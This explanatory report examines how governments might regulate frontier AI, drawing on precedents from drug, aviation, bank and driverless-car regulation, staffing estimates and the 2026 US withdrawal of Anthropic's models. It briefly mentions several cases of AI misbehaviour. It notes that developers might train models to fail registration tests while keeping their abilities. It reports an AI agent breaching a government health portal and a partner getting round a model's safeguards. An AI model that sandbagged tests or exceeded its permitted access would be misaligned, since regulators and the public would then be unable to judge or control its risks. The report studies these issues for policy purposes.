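To know whether the 1838 steamboat act helped or delayed the 1852 act, a historian would need to know what Congress would have done without the 1838 act. Explosions that horrified the public also led to both acts. US drug laws from 1906 to 1962 became stronger after disasters too. A country with frequent disasters might pass a weak law and then a strong one even if the weak law made no difference.

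The choice of examples can also mislead. Historians of a strong law look for what came before it and often find a weak one. When a weak law blocks a stronger one, the stronger law never exists, so there is less to study. Looking only at today's strong laws would therefore make weak laws seem more likely to lead to stronger ones than they are, while looking only at notorious failures such as the 1976 chemicals act would make them seem less likely to.

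Langlois and his co-authors had 36 years of data on explosions but could not be sure how much the 1852 act had achieved. Each of these histories is only one observation of whether a weak law led to a strong one. Researchers could compare many states that did and did not pass a weak law, but those that passed one may already have cared more about the problem.

### Experiments on public support

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by randomly choosing who hears about a weak measure. But it can test only part of the theory, such as whether weak measures satisfy people who would otherwise demand more.

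Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary measures by companies change support for strict rules among voters, environmental activists and government officials. As Malhotra (2019) explains, they asked participants whether they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks, then described a voluntary measure and asked again. Some participants read that companies would make their containers from 70% recycled material, and others read 30%. Participants were also told that either all or half of companies would take part.

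All three groups became less supportive of strict rules. The number of companies that joined mattered more than how much they promised. The researchers used the answers to simulate political contests between supporters and opponents of regulation. Supporters won 68% of the contests when companies did nothing, 16% when all companies took a modest step and 4% when all took a larger one. An industry could therefore get most of the political benefit from a promise that costs it little, provided that every company joins.

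These percentages come from simulations, not real votes, so they are a poor guide to how often a voluntary programme would defeat a bill. People who answer the same question twice may also change their answer because they think the researchers expect them to.

Two other studies found that when a company announces that it will adopt a practice such as using cage-free eggs, public support for a law requiring that practice can increase, depending on people's political views. Malhotra and his co-authors asked instead about much stricter rules. A voluntary measure might therefore help a government make that measure compulsory while making it harder to go further.

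A separate set of six experiments, published in 2019, tested whether a "nudge", a small change in how a choice is presented, reduces support for a carbon tax. The nudge enrolled households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out, and the tax was $40 per ton of carbon. Some participants could choose only whether to introduce the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, the researchers changed which policy people considered first.

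| Participants | Nudge | Support for the tax alone or considered first | Support with the nudge available or considered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 people | Renewable energy | 70% | 55% |
| About 400 people, told that the tax would raise living costs | Renewable energy | 45% | 26% |
| About 400 people, told the same | Retirement savings | 44% | 44% |
| About 400 people | Renewable energy | 61% | 43% |
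| About 320 graduates of a public policy school | Renewable energy | 76% | 59% |

The retirement nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to choose two policies. They seem to have treated the energy nudge as a substitute for the tax. In another experiment with 800 people, support fell by about eight percentage points in both versions tested, but chance could explain either fall.

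The last experiment tested ways to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. It was 72% if the researchers explained that the nudge would have little effect on total emissions, and 73% if they pointed out that the government could use the revenue to reduce other taxes. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge, which stayed at around 80%.

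This suggests that legislators can pass a weak measure without losing support for a stronger one if they are honest about how little it will do. But they may not want to admit this, because politicians like to take credit for solving problems and companies benefit if the public feels reassured. The experiments also measured opinions within minutes, so they cannot show whether people would still feel satisfied a few years later, after the weak measure had failed.

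### The foot in the door

Another body of research seems to support starting small. In a 1966 experiment, researchers asked Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front garden. Only 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a tiny road-safety sign. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. One explanation is that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as helpful.

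In 1983, Arthur Beaman and his co-authors combined the results of many later experiments and found that the effect was weak and sometimes went the other way. A second review, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions, so the first request explained about 3% of the variation in whether people agreed to the second. The effect appeared only when the request was for a good cause.

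Even a strong effect would be weak evidence about how legislatures behave. The homeowner who accepts the small sign is the same person who later considers the large one, but elections may replace many of the legislators who voted for a weak law. After a weak law passes, the regulated companies can also organise and lobby against the next one, and no psychology experiment includes such opposition.

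### Policies designed to tighten

Some political scientists who study climate policy focus more on companies than on public opinion. Jonas Meckling and his colleagues argued in 2015 that governments should often begin by subsidizing clean energy, which creates businesses that gain from stricter rules. As these businesses grow, they can lobby against the companies that would lose from those rules. Clean energy also becomes cheaper, so a later carbon price hurts voters less. This approach is known as policy sequencing.

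The European Union's carbon market started weak and became stricter in steps. When it opened in 2005, governments gave companies nearly all their emission permits for free, and issued so many that the price fell almost to zero in 2007. But the market already required companies to measure their emissions and surrender a permit for each ton, so the EU could tighten it by issuing fewer permits, without building a new system. The limit on emissions from power plants and factories fell by 1.74% a year from 2013, 2.2% from 2021 and 4.3% from 2024. By 2022 a permit cost around €80.

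Writing future increases into a law does not guarantee them. France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 at €7 per ton and scheduled steep increases. After the "yellow vest" protests over fuel prices began in late 2018, the government froze the tax at €44.60. The schedule had partly worked, since the tax had risen more than sixfold in four years. But drivers could see the tax at the petrol pump, and they far outnumbered the companies that gained from it.

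The procedure for changing a rule matters too. The 1987 Montreal Protocol at first required countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It also let members speed up the cuts by a vote, without each country having to ratify a new treaty. By 1992 members had agreed that rich countries would stop making most of these chemicals by 1996. New evidence of damage and new substitutes made this easier. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable way to outvote a country that opposed verification.

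These cases suggest that whether a weak law gets stronger depends partly on who will want to strengthen it and how many people would have to agree. A law that creates a monitoring system and lets an agency tighten the limits is more likely to be strengthened than one that only the legislature can change. But the first kind is harder to pass, because opponents can see that it might lead to stricter limits.

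Starting with weak rules has a drawback even if stronger ones eventually follow. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical model of activists, companies and regulators, found that letting companies regulate themselves saves administrative costs but causes delays. A ten-year delay would matter less for a problem that grows slowly than for a technology that could do irreversible harm within that time.

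### Pre-emption

A weak law can directly block a stronger one, whatever the public thinks, through pre-emption, which is when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's rules. For example, if a US federal law pre-empts state laws on a subject, states can no longer enforce stricter rules of their own.

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviews how Congress has preempted state laws on past technologies. The clearest example of a weak rule replacing a stronger one is a 2014 Vermont law that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a law that cancelled such state requirements and set what Fu and Phillips-Robins call "a far weaker federal standard". Most experts thought genetically modified food was no more dangerous than other food, so consumers probably lost little.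 But Congress could use the same procedure to remove a state law that prevented serious harm.

Pre-emption can also accompany strong rules. In the late 1980s many states were considering their own nutrition labels, and food companies asked Congress for a single standard. State officials feared it would be weak, but Congress wrote tough rules and let states enforce them, though not change them.

Car companies took a similar path. They opposed California's limits on exhaust fumes in the early 1960s and then argued that California was a special case. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits too, the companies called for a national standard. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules but let California apply for permission to keep setting its own, which the industry could accept because it meant two standards rather than many.

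Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress is most likely to act when an industry fears a growing number of state laws more than any single federal one. State laws therefore give supporters of regulation something to bargain with, especially if other states copy them, as some have copied California's AI law. The industry wants federal law to pre-empt state laws, and supporters of regulation can demand a stronger national rule in return. Once Congress has granted pre-emption, the industry has much less reason to agree to anything further.

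What replaces the state laws that Congress cancels therefore matters a great deal. Congress has usually put a federal rule in their place. A 2025 proposal would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws without replacing them, and the Senate rejected it that July.

Congress can pass a weak law without pre-empting state laws. If it sets a minimum standard and leaves states free to go further, the federal law's weakness matters less. If companies will accept a federal law only with pre-emption, Congress can limit the pre-emption to the subjects the law covers, or make it expire after a few years. The industry would then have to return to Congress for an extension, and its opponents could ask for stronger rules in exchange.

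## How far do these records apply to frontier AI?

A precedent is informative if the conditions that made an instrument succeed or fail also exist in the new industry. The FDA's veto works partly because a company earns nothing from a new drug until it runs convincing trials. A government could put AI companies in the same position by withholding permission to sell their models. But the veto also works because trials can measure whether a drug helps or harms patients, and nobody has an equally good test for a general-purpose AI model.

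### A search for precedents

Researchers often choose precedents by intuition, which favours agencies they already know. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, instead searched across all the US federal agencies for which they could find data and scored each on five measures.

| What they wanted to measure | What they counted | What the count misses |
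|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Words such as "shall" and "must" in the agency's regulations | Whether anyone enforces them |
| Expertise | The share of staff with a doctorate | Outside experts who advise the agency |
| Enforcement against powerful firms | Large fines since 2000 on companies now in the S&P 500 | Other sanctions, such as making a company suspend sales |
| Use of risk assessment | Related terms in the regulations | What officials do from day to day |
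| Attention to uncertainty | Related terms in the regulations | What officials do from day to day |

Sixteen regulators scored in the top 5% overall. The EPA came first, with nearly twice the score of the second-place Federal Reserve. The list includes five other financial regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the FDA, the FAA and the FAA's office for commercial space launches.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues offer these agencies as candidates for study rather than models to copy. A high score does not guarantee success. The EPA spent decades barely able to use its power to ban chemicals, and the SEC scored above 99% of agencies despite failing to restrain Bear Stearns. The FDA's highest-scoring regulation concerned food labels. The researchers also discarded a sixth measure, attention to unlikely but very severe risks, because the results were not valid, so the search cannot identify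 the agencies that handle potential catastrophes best.

Choosing high scorers is a reasonable way to find strong regulators, but it cannot show that their strength prevented disasters, because it leaves out weak regulators that might have done just as well. It also favours regulators that still existed in 2023, since the staffing data came from that year, long after Congress had abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw Washington Mutual and AIG's parent company.

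The record can also omit successes. If a reviewer's questions persuade a company to drop a dangerous drug, nobody dies and few people hear about it. Frances Kelsey became famous because thalidomide injured babies in other countries. The record therefore leaves out some agencies that failed and many disasters that agencies prevented, and there is no reason to expect these gaps to cancel out.

People also tend to forget alarms that came to nothing. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, recall that when scientists announced a cell with a synthetic genome in 2010, Congress held a hearing and commentators feared that amateurs would create new viruses. A study three years later found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. The episode is a useful warning against panic, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters, because a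 catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 90% chance of not happening in ten years.

### Five points of comparison

| | Drugs | Airliners | Banks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a regulator measure safety? | Yes, in trials for a particular illness | Largely, with tests against detailed standards | Partly, with capital and cash ratios | For some dangers, but not for a model as a whole |
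| How many firms and products are there? | Many firms and about 50 novel drugs a year | A few large manufacturers and few new designs | Thousands of banks | A few leading developers, but many modified models and applications |
| How fast do they change? | An approved drug stays the same | A design can fly for decades | A bank can triple in size in two years | Developers release new models within months and update them in between |
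| Who has the expertise? | Companies, universities and the FDA | Mostly manufacturers | Banks and their supervisors | Mostly developers |
| Can society survive an accident and learn from it? | Usually | Usually | Usually, at great cost | Usually, but perhaps not in the worst cases |

The largest difference is in measuring safety. As Guha and colleagues point out, a crash test can imitate common collisions because everyone knows what a car is for. A general-purpose model has no single use. A regulator can test it for a particular danger, such as whether it helps a novice make a biological weapon, but a good result is weak evidence about dangers nobody thought to test. The result may also go out of date, because people can make a released model more capable by training it further, connecting it to other software or finding better ways to prompt it.

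The number of developers is more encouraging. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, argues that officials would have few models to review, because only the largest training runs produce models that could cause large-scale harm. But it also notes that a leading model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and that by late 2023 a model with only 7 billion scored higher on a widely used test of knowledge. If dangerous abilities also start to appear in smaller models, a regulator will have to review many more models or let some dangerous ones through.

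Slow reviews are a bigger problem when a technology changes quickly. A developer that finishes a new model every four months would have two successors ready before a 12-month review of the first ended. An agency could work faster, but the FDA's experience with deadlines suggests that it might then check less carefully.

Frontier AI resembles aviation in its number of leading firms and banking in its speed, but unlike both, it has no agreed measure of safety. Lessons about incentives are likely to carry over better than lessons about testing. An auditor who depends on a client for work has a reason to please that client, whether the client makes dye or AI models, but flight tests are useful only for aircraft.

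### Learning from disasters

Regulators of drugs and aircraft gained much of their power after people died. Congress tightened drug law after a poisonous medicine killed people in 1937, and again after thalidomide. In 1958 it created the agency that became the FAA, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people.

*Certified Safe* compares AI today to the period just before the 1937 disaster. The maker's laboratory had checked the medicine only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. When doctors reported deaths, chemists identified the poison. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles, and they recovered 234 gallons.

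Congress could learn from this disaster because the harm was limited, the cause was clear and inspectors could lock up what was left. An AI catastrophe might have none of these features. An engineered virus would keep spreading after investigators traced its origin. Thieves could copy a stolen model faster than officials could find it. If people lost control of a very capable system, they might have no chance to write a better law afterwards.

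Smaller accidents might come first and persuade governments to act. The accident at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, but it transformed the US nuclear industry. Governments have sometimes acted before any known accident. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and two years later the US National Institutes of Health issued safety rules for the laboratories it funded. But those rules did not bind privately funded laboratories, so they were much weaker than a general licensing requirement.

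Governments also learn little from a small accident about a disaster with different causes. BP reduced minor injuries at its refineries without preventing the Texas City explosion. Harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice may likewise lead to better rules on such advice without reducing the risk of a stolen or uncontrollable model. A government that waits for the kind of evidence that persuaded Congress in 1938 is assuming that the first serious failure will be survivable and will have similar causes to the worst one.

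### The case for FDA-style approval

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that a regulator has most power before a product goes on sale, when the company needs its permission. At that point even a very rich company has a strong reason to cooperate, whereas it can treat a later fine as a business expense. Requiring approval also produces knowledge, because companies have to investigate their own products. The institute wants AI companies to show the benefits of their systems as well as the harms they might do, as drug companies already must.

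The institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It thinks FDA-style approval suits particular applications better than the general models they are built on, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general model might cause. For general models, it suggests that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a better guide.

*Certified Safe* proposes requiring approval for the general models themselves. A developer planning a very large training run would first submit the model's design, a timetable, forecasts of its abilities and its security measures. If the regulator allowed the training, the two would agree on safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and the regulator would check the results. The approval would specify how the developer could release the model and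 how it must monitor the model afterwards.

A model can do harm before it has any customers, which is a reason to require permission before training. A thief could copy the file containing the model's parameters and use the model without paying to train it, and the developer can use it internally. The FDA similarly controls human trials because an experimental drug can hurt people long before it goes on sale.

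*Certified Safe* bases its process mainly on the FAA's and notes that US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure makes the precedent look stronger than it is, because it leaves out the 737 MAX crashes abroad and because certification was only one cause of safer US flights.

Critics question which companies to include, what standards to apply and what to do when a model changes. The AI Now Institute observes that if the law covered every company that develops AI internally, Walmart would be an AI company. A threshold for training computation is clearer, but when the US government set one at 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2023, no model then in use reached it. A computation threshold also leaves out where people use a model, which affects how much harm it can do.

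The lack of standards is a more serious problem, and *Certified Safe* lists it among the main obstacles to its own plan. Developers and officials would need a complete set of requirements and a reliable experiment to test each one. Until these exist, a government could require approval only for a few dangers it knows how to test for. This would be more practical but offer little protection against unexpected ones.

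The FDA already has some experience regulating AI products that change. Guha and colleagues report that it had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, the first in 1995. The agency has begun to let companies agree on a plan for certain updates in advance, so they need not apply again for each one. This is practical for software that looks for tumours in scans, because the FDA can check whether an updated version still finds them. Agreeing on updates in advance is much harder for a model that people use for thousands of purposes, which supports the AI Now Institute's preference for approving applications of AI.

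Courts may make it harder for a regulator to keep up. A law on a fast-moving technology has to use some broad terms, and until 2024 US judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of ambiguous terms. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The AI Now Institute therefore recommends that any new law state explicitly which terms the agency may define.

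### Why a weaker instrument may not be easier

Starting with something simpler than approval may not avoid these difficulties. Guha and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found that each needs technical methods and government capacity that may not exist.

Disclosure looks easiest because officials can ask for all "relevant" information without fully understanding the technology. But a developer may be unable to explain why its model gives a certain answer or predict how people will misuse it. Even simple facts can be hard to collect. In 2020 a presidential order told federal agencies to list their own uses of AI. At most half of the agencies known to use AI published a list, and one agency's list omitted its face-scanning system. An earlier attempt to compile such a list took about 30 Stanford students more than a year. Somebody also has to check what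 companies disclose. US regulators stopped randomly checking food labels, so the accuracy of hundreds of thousands of labels depended largely on the food industry.

Registration requires a clear rule about which models to register. A size threshold would miss small but capable models. If the rule uses test scores, developers may train a model to fail the test while keeping its abilities. Nvidia responded to US export limits on powerful chips by designing slower ones that fell just below the threshold. A broad rule would cover too many models, since the website Hugging Face alone hosted more than 120,000 at one count. Agencies do not always enforce even a simple register. In a sample of clinical trials, almost 55% broke US rules on reporting results, yet officials avoided imposing the available fines, which could reach thousands of dollars a day.

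Licensing has the same problems, and it also requires regulators to decide what is safe enough, when an update needs a new licence and how to stop unlicensed developers abroad. It can also protect large companies from competition, because they can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), an earlier brief by the same researchers, estimates that a licensing system would take months or years to set up.

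Auditors need agreed standards too. New York City passed a law requiring companies to audit hiring software for bias, but delayed enforcement twice while officials worked out what the audits should measure. Technical standards can take decades to develop. US researchers began work on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, but a standard that let different live scanners work together came out only in 1993. Inspectors can disagree even when standards exist. In one study, health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to record a major violation, although training and peer review made them more consistent. Companies can also restrict what auditors see. HireVue, which sells hiring software, announced that it had passed a civil rights audit but made readers sign a confidentiality agreement to see the report.

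The four instruments still differ in how hard they are to run. Guha and colleagues call disclosure "rather simple" compared with the others, and licensing remains the most demanding. Their examples show that a weak instrument is easy to run mainly when nobody checks whether firms comply. Once officials must verify a disclosure, they need many of the same experts and tests as they would for an audit. The researchers also deliberately set politics aside, so their argument does not show that a legislature could pass a licensing law as easily as a disclosure law.

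They recommend reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government supervision, which they think would help officials learn about the risks without a drastic increase in staff. They also warn against regulating AI when regulating something else would work better. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials and a laboratory, so stricter checks on suppliers might stop attackers whether or not they use AI. To support this, the researchers gave an example in which Wikipedia had much the same information as ChatGPT. Models have since become far more capable, so that comparison is out of date, but checks on suppliers would still be useful.

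### Driverless cars

Driverless cars may be the closest precedent, because they are AI products that can kill people and already operate under two kinds of regulation. In California, a company needs state permits to test the cars, deploy them and charge passengers. Federal law requires no such approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which do not test how well software drives, and the federal regulator can demand a recall if it finds a safety defect.

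In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Twenty-two days later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Officials said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had not shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged her, which Cruise disputed. The company stopped driverless rides across the country within days. It announced a federal recall of 950 cars in November, when they were already off the road.

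The permits let California act without first proving a defect in court, and gave Cruise a strong reason to answer officials' questions. But the state had allowed Cruise to expand its paid service only two months before the accident, so the permit requirement did not prevent the harm. The regulator also depended on the company for crucial information, as the FAA did with Boeing.

A recall can do little more than record a repair already made. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because their software made the same error in predicting where the truck was going. Waymo had already updated its fleet when it announced a recall two months later. When every car runs the same software, one error can affect the whole fleet, but one update can also correct it.

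California used its powers more narrowly in November 2026. Several Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction area on a freeway, and one had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways but let them continue on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had also issued two federal safety recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A regulator that controls permits can keep cars away from a specific danger while engineers work on a fix.

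Officials could also weigh the freeway incidents against more than 270 million driverless miles, over which Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That record is much weaker evidence about deaths, because at the average US rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three fatalities over the same distance. Officials would have no such record for an AI catastrophe.

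California can also order a company to take its cars off the road. A government with similar powers over AI could order a developer to stop running a model on its own servers, or to withdraw it from a particular use. But it could not recover every copy of a model that the developer had published or thieves had stolen. For those models, a regulator can reliably enforce its decisions only before publication or theft.

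## Do governments have the staff, expertise and powers to oversee frontier AI?

Before officials order a developer to hold back a model, they need to find out how dangerous it is. Stein and colleagues used their comparison of nine auditing regimes to estimate how many people this would take. The regimes cover airliners, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

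The researchers rated each industry's risks as low, medium or high on several measures, using rough proxies. For example, they judged how uncertain a risk was from the length of the technical standards and the share of those standards still unfinished, and took the potential harm to outsiders from the UK's National Risk Register. They then ranked the regimes by how much of the work governments did themselves. Governments were most involved in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation, where mistakes can be serious and a few firms dominate the market. Private auditors were most involved in radio devices and company accounts, where there are too many products or firms for officials to check each one. The study covered only nine cases, so it can't show what causes governments to get involved.

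### An estimate of the staff required

Stein and colleagues took each industry's number of public auditors per billion dollars of revenue and scaled it to $25 billion, the estimated size of the US generative AI industry in 2024.

| Industry used as the model | Public auditors needed for US AI at the same rate |
|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 250–400 |
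| Medical devices | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings, radio devices or company accounts | Fewer than 30 |

If the risks of frontier AI stay high and only a few companies develop it, the researchers expect governments to do much of the checking themselves, as they do in aviation. A jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU would then need hundreds of staff.

Eleven specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits replied when asked how much work it would take to audit a single model. They estimated that one or two people could check whether a company has sound procedures for managing risk in up to a month. Testing a high-risk model itself would involve four kinds of test, such as having weapons experts try to extract dangerous help from it, and they expected each kind to need 10 to 100 people for a month. All four would therefore need the equivalent of 40 to 400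 people working for a month. A regulator that ran all four on 20 new high-risk models or major updates a year would need roughly 70 to 670 full-time testers.

Stein and colleagues call their staffing figures "a first, simplistic estimate". The first method bases the number of auditors on revenue, which is a poor guide to the amount of work. If AI companies quadrupled their sales without releasing more models, the estimate would still quadruple. The nuclear figure is the least reliable. Dividing 36 officials by an estimated $0.36 billion market for nuclear cybersecurity gives 100 officials per billion dollars, but they use 67. Even so, both methods suggest that a few dozen people would be too few to test every frontier model thoroughly.

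### The agencies in late 2026

| Body | Powers over frontier developers | Staff, money and pay |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access, test models, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover | 36 people in the unit that evaluates models |
| UK AI Security Institute | None in law | £100 million for the taskforce that preceded it; most technical jobs advertised at £65,000–£145,000 in 2025 |
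| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None of its own | About $15 million for fiscal year 2026 |
| California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | The emergency office receives incident reports; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Both have many other duties |
| New York's attorney general and Department of Financial Services | The department will collect developers' disclosures; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | A new office within the department; the law takes effect in January 2027 |
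| Australia's planned regulator | Would penalise companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks or report incidents late | Not yet set up |

The EU's AI Office has the broadest powers of the existing bodies. It gained them on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If all 36 did nothing but test 20 models a year, each model would get about 22 months of one person's work, roughly half the specialists' lowest estimate. The unit does have some help. The AI Act lets the office appoint independent experts to evaluate models, and the European Commission planned in 2024 for an office of more than 140 people, although many of them fund research or handle other parts of the Act.

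AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human supervision, will add to regulators' work. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that overseeing them takes deep expertise and expensive institutions that governments are struggling to provide. It also warns that the EU AI Act divides enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities, which could delay action, and that occasional checks are poorly suited to systems that act continuously.

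The UK's AI Security Institute has more expertise than power. Its senior staff have included researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it publishes Inspect, a free toolkit for testing models. But it cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a company. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. It can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, which gives it a reason not to offend developers.

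CAISI, the US counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal year 2026, of which $55 million was for AI and $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for full funding. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, for a total of about $15 million. Spending all of that on salaries and none on computers would pay for 82 to 100 deep-learning engineers at the market rates that Stein and colleagues collected.

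California and New York have assigned oversight of frontier AI to offices that already do other work. Their laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so the states need staff who can judge whether a plan is adequate and whether the company has followed it. New York's financial regulator has long examined banks and insurers, so its examiners know how to question a company's managers, but they would need specialist help to assess a model's test results.

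Australia decided to create a regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal in June 2026 and officials did not hear about it until September. The existing AI Safety Institute would test the models while the new regulator handled enforcement, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This split would keep the testers out of disputes over penalties but leave the regulator dependent on another body's staff. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do the tests.

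### The US power to withdraw a model

The US government has shown more power over frontier AI than CAISI's lack of legal authority suggests. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) recounts that companies with early access warned that the model could endanger critical infrastructure. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

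The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides with the help of a classified test. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The test covers only hacking, so the framework might not cover a model that was much better at designing pathogens than at breaking into computers. NIST, the parent of the government's main civilian testing centre, has only a consulting role.

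The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required one without relying on a statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt.

On the evening of 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took a different approach and told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two most powerful models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

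Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains how an export rule could have this effect. US export law covers technical information as well as goods, and it treats giving controlled information to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The Commerce Department can also send a company a letter that requires a licence immediately, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

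Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis was plausible but uncertain. A model's parameter file is clearly technology, but it stays on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model. It is much less clear whether remote use counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

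The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had got around Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone build a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. On either account, the order followed another company's finding, much as the FAA has relied on manufacturers to report faults.

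Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls, and Fable returned the next day. According to DW, the company had promised to look for and deal with security risks and to cooperate with the government. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed, but set no criteria for doing so, as the law firm Spencer Fane notes in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. The agreement did not settle whether the original order was lawful.

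On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had approved a wider release, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The left-leaning centre concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion.

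The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for information about it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose early access to many of the models it was set up to test. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) mentioned reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results.

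Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers. But *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that officials could still reveal which kinds of ability they look for, how much evidence they require and how the NSA director decides. Without this information, developers don't know what to fix, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies alike.

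Unequal treatment was a concern in this case. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court over an attempt to label it a "supply chain risk", and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. The James Madison Institute warns that a White House that can hold up a company's revenue can demand concessions, including over what a model may output. These concerns don't show that the order against Anthropic was unjustified. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic, accepts that it may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

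The episode shows that a government can get a model off the market within hours if the developer runs the model on its own servers. The United States lacked a standard way to assess the danger and a range of milder measures, as Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. On the enforcement pyramid, officials had informal persuasion at the base, a shutdown at the peak and very little in between. California's order keeping Waymo's driverless cars off freeways is an example of the narrower restrictions that were missing.

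Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for restricting models. The Center for American Progress would add public disclosure and a right to challenge restrictions in court. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something similar a few days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if outside assessors found the risk unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism.

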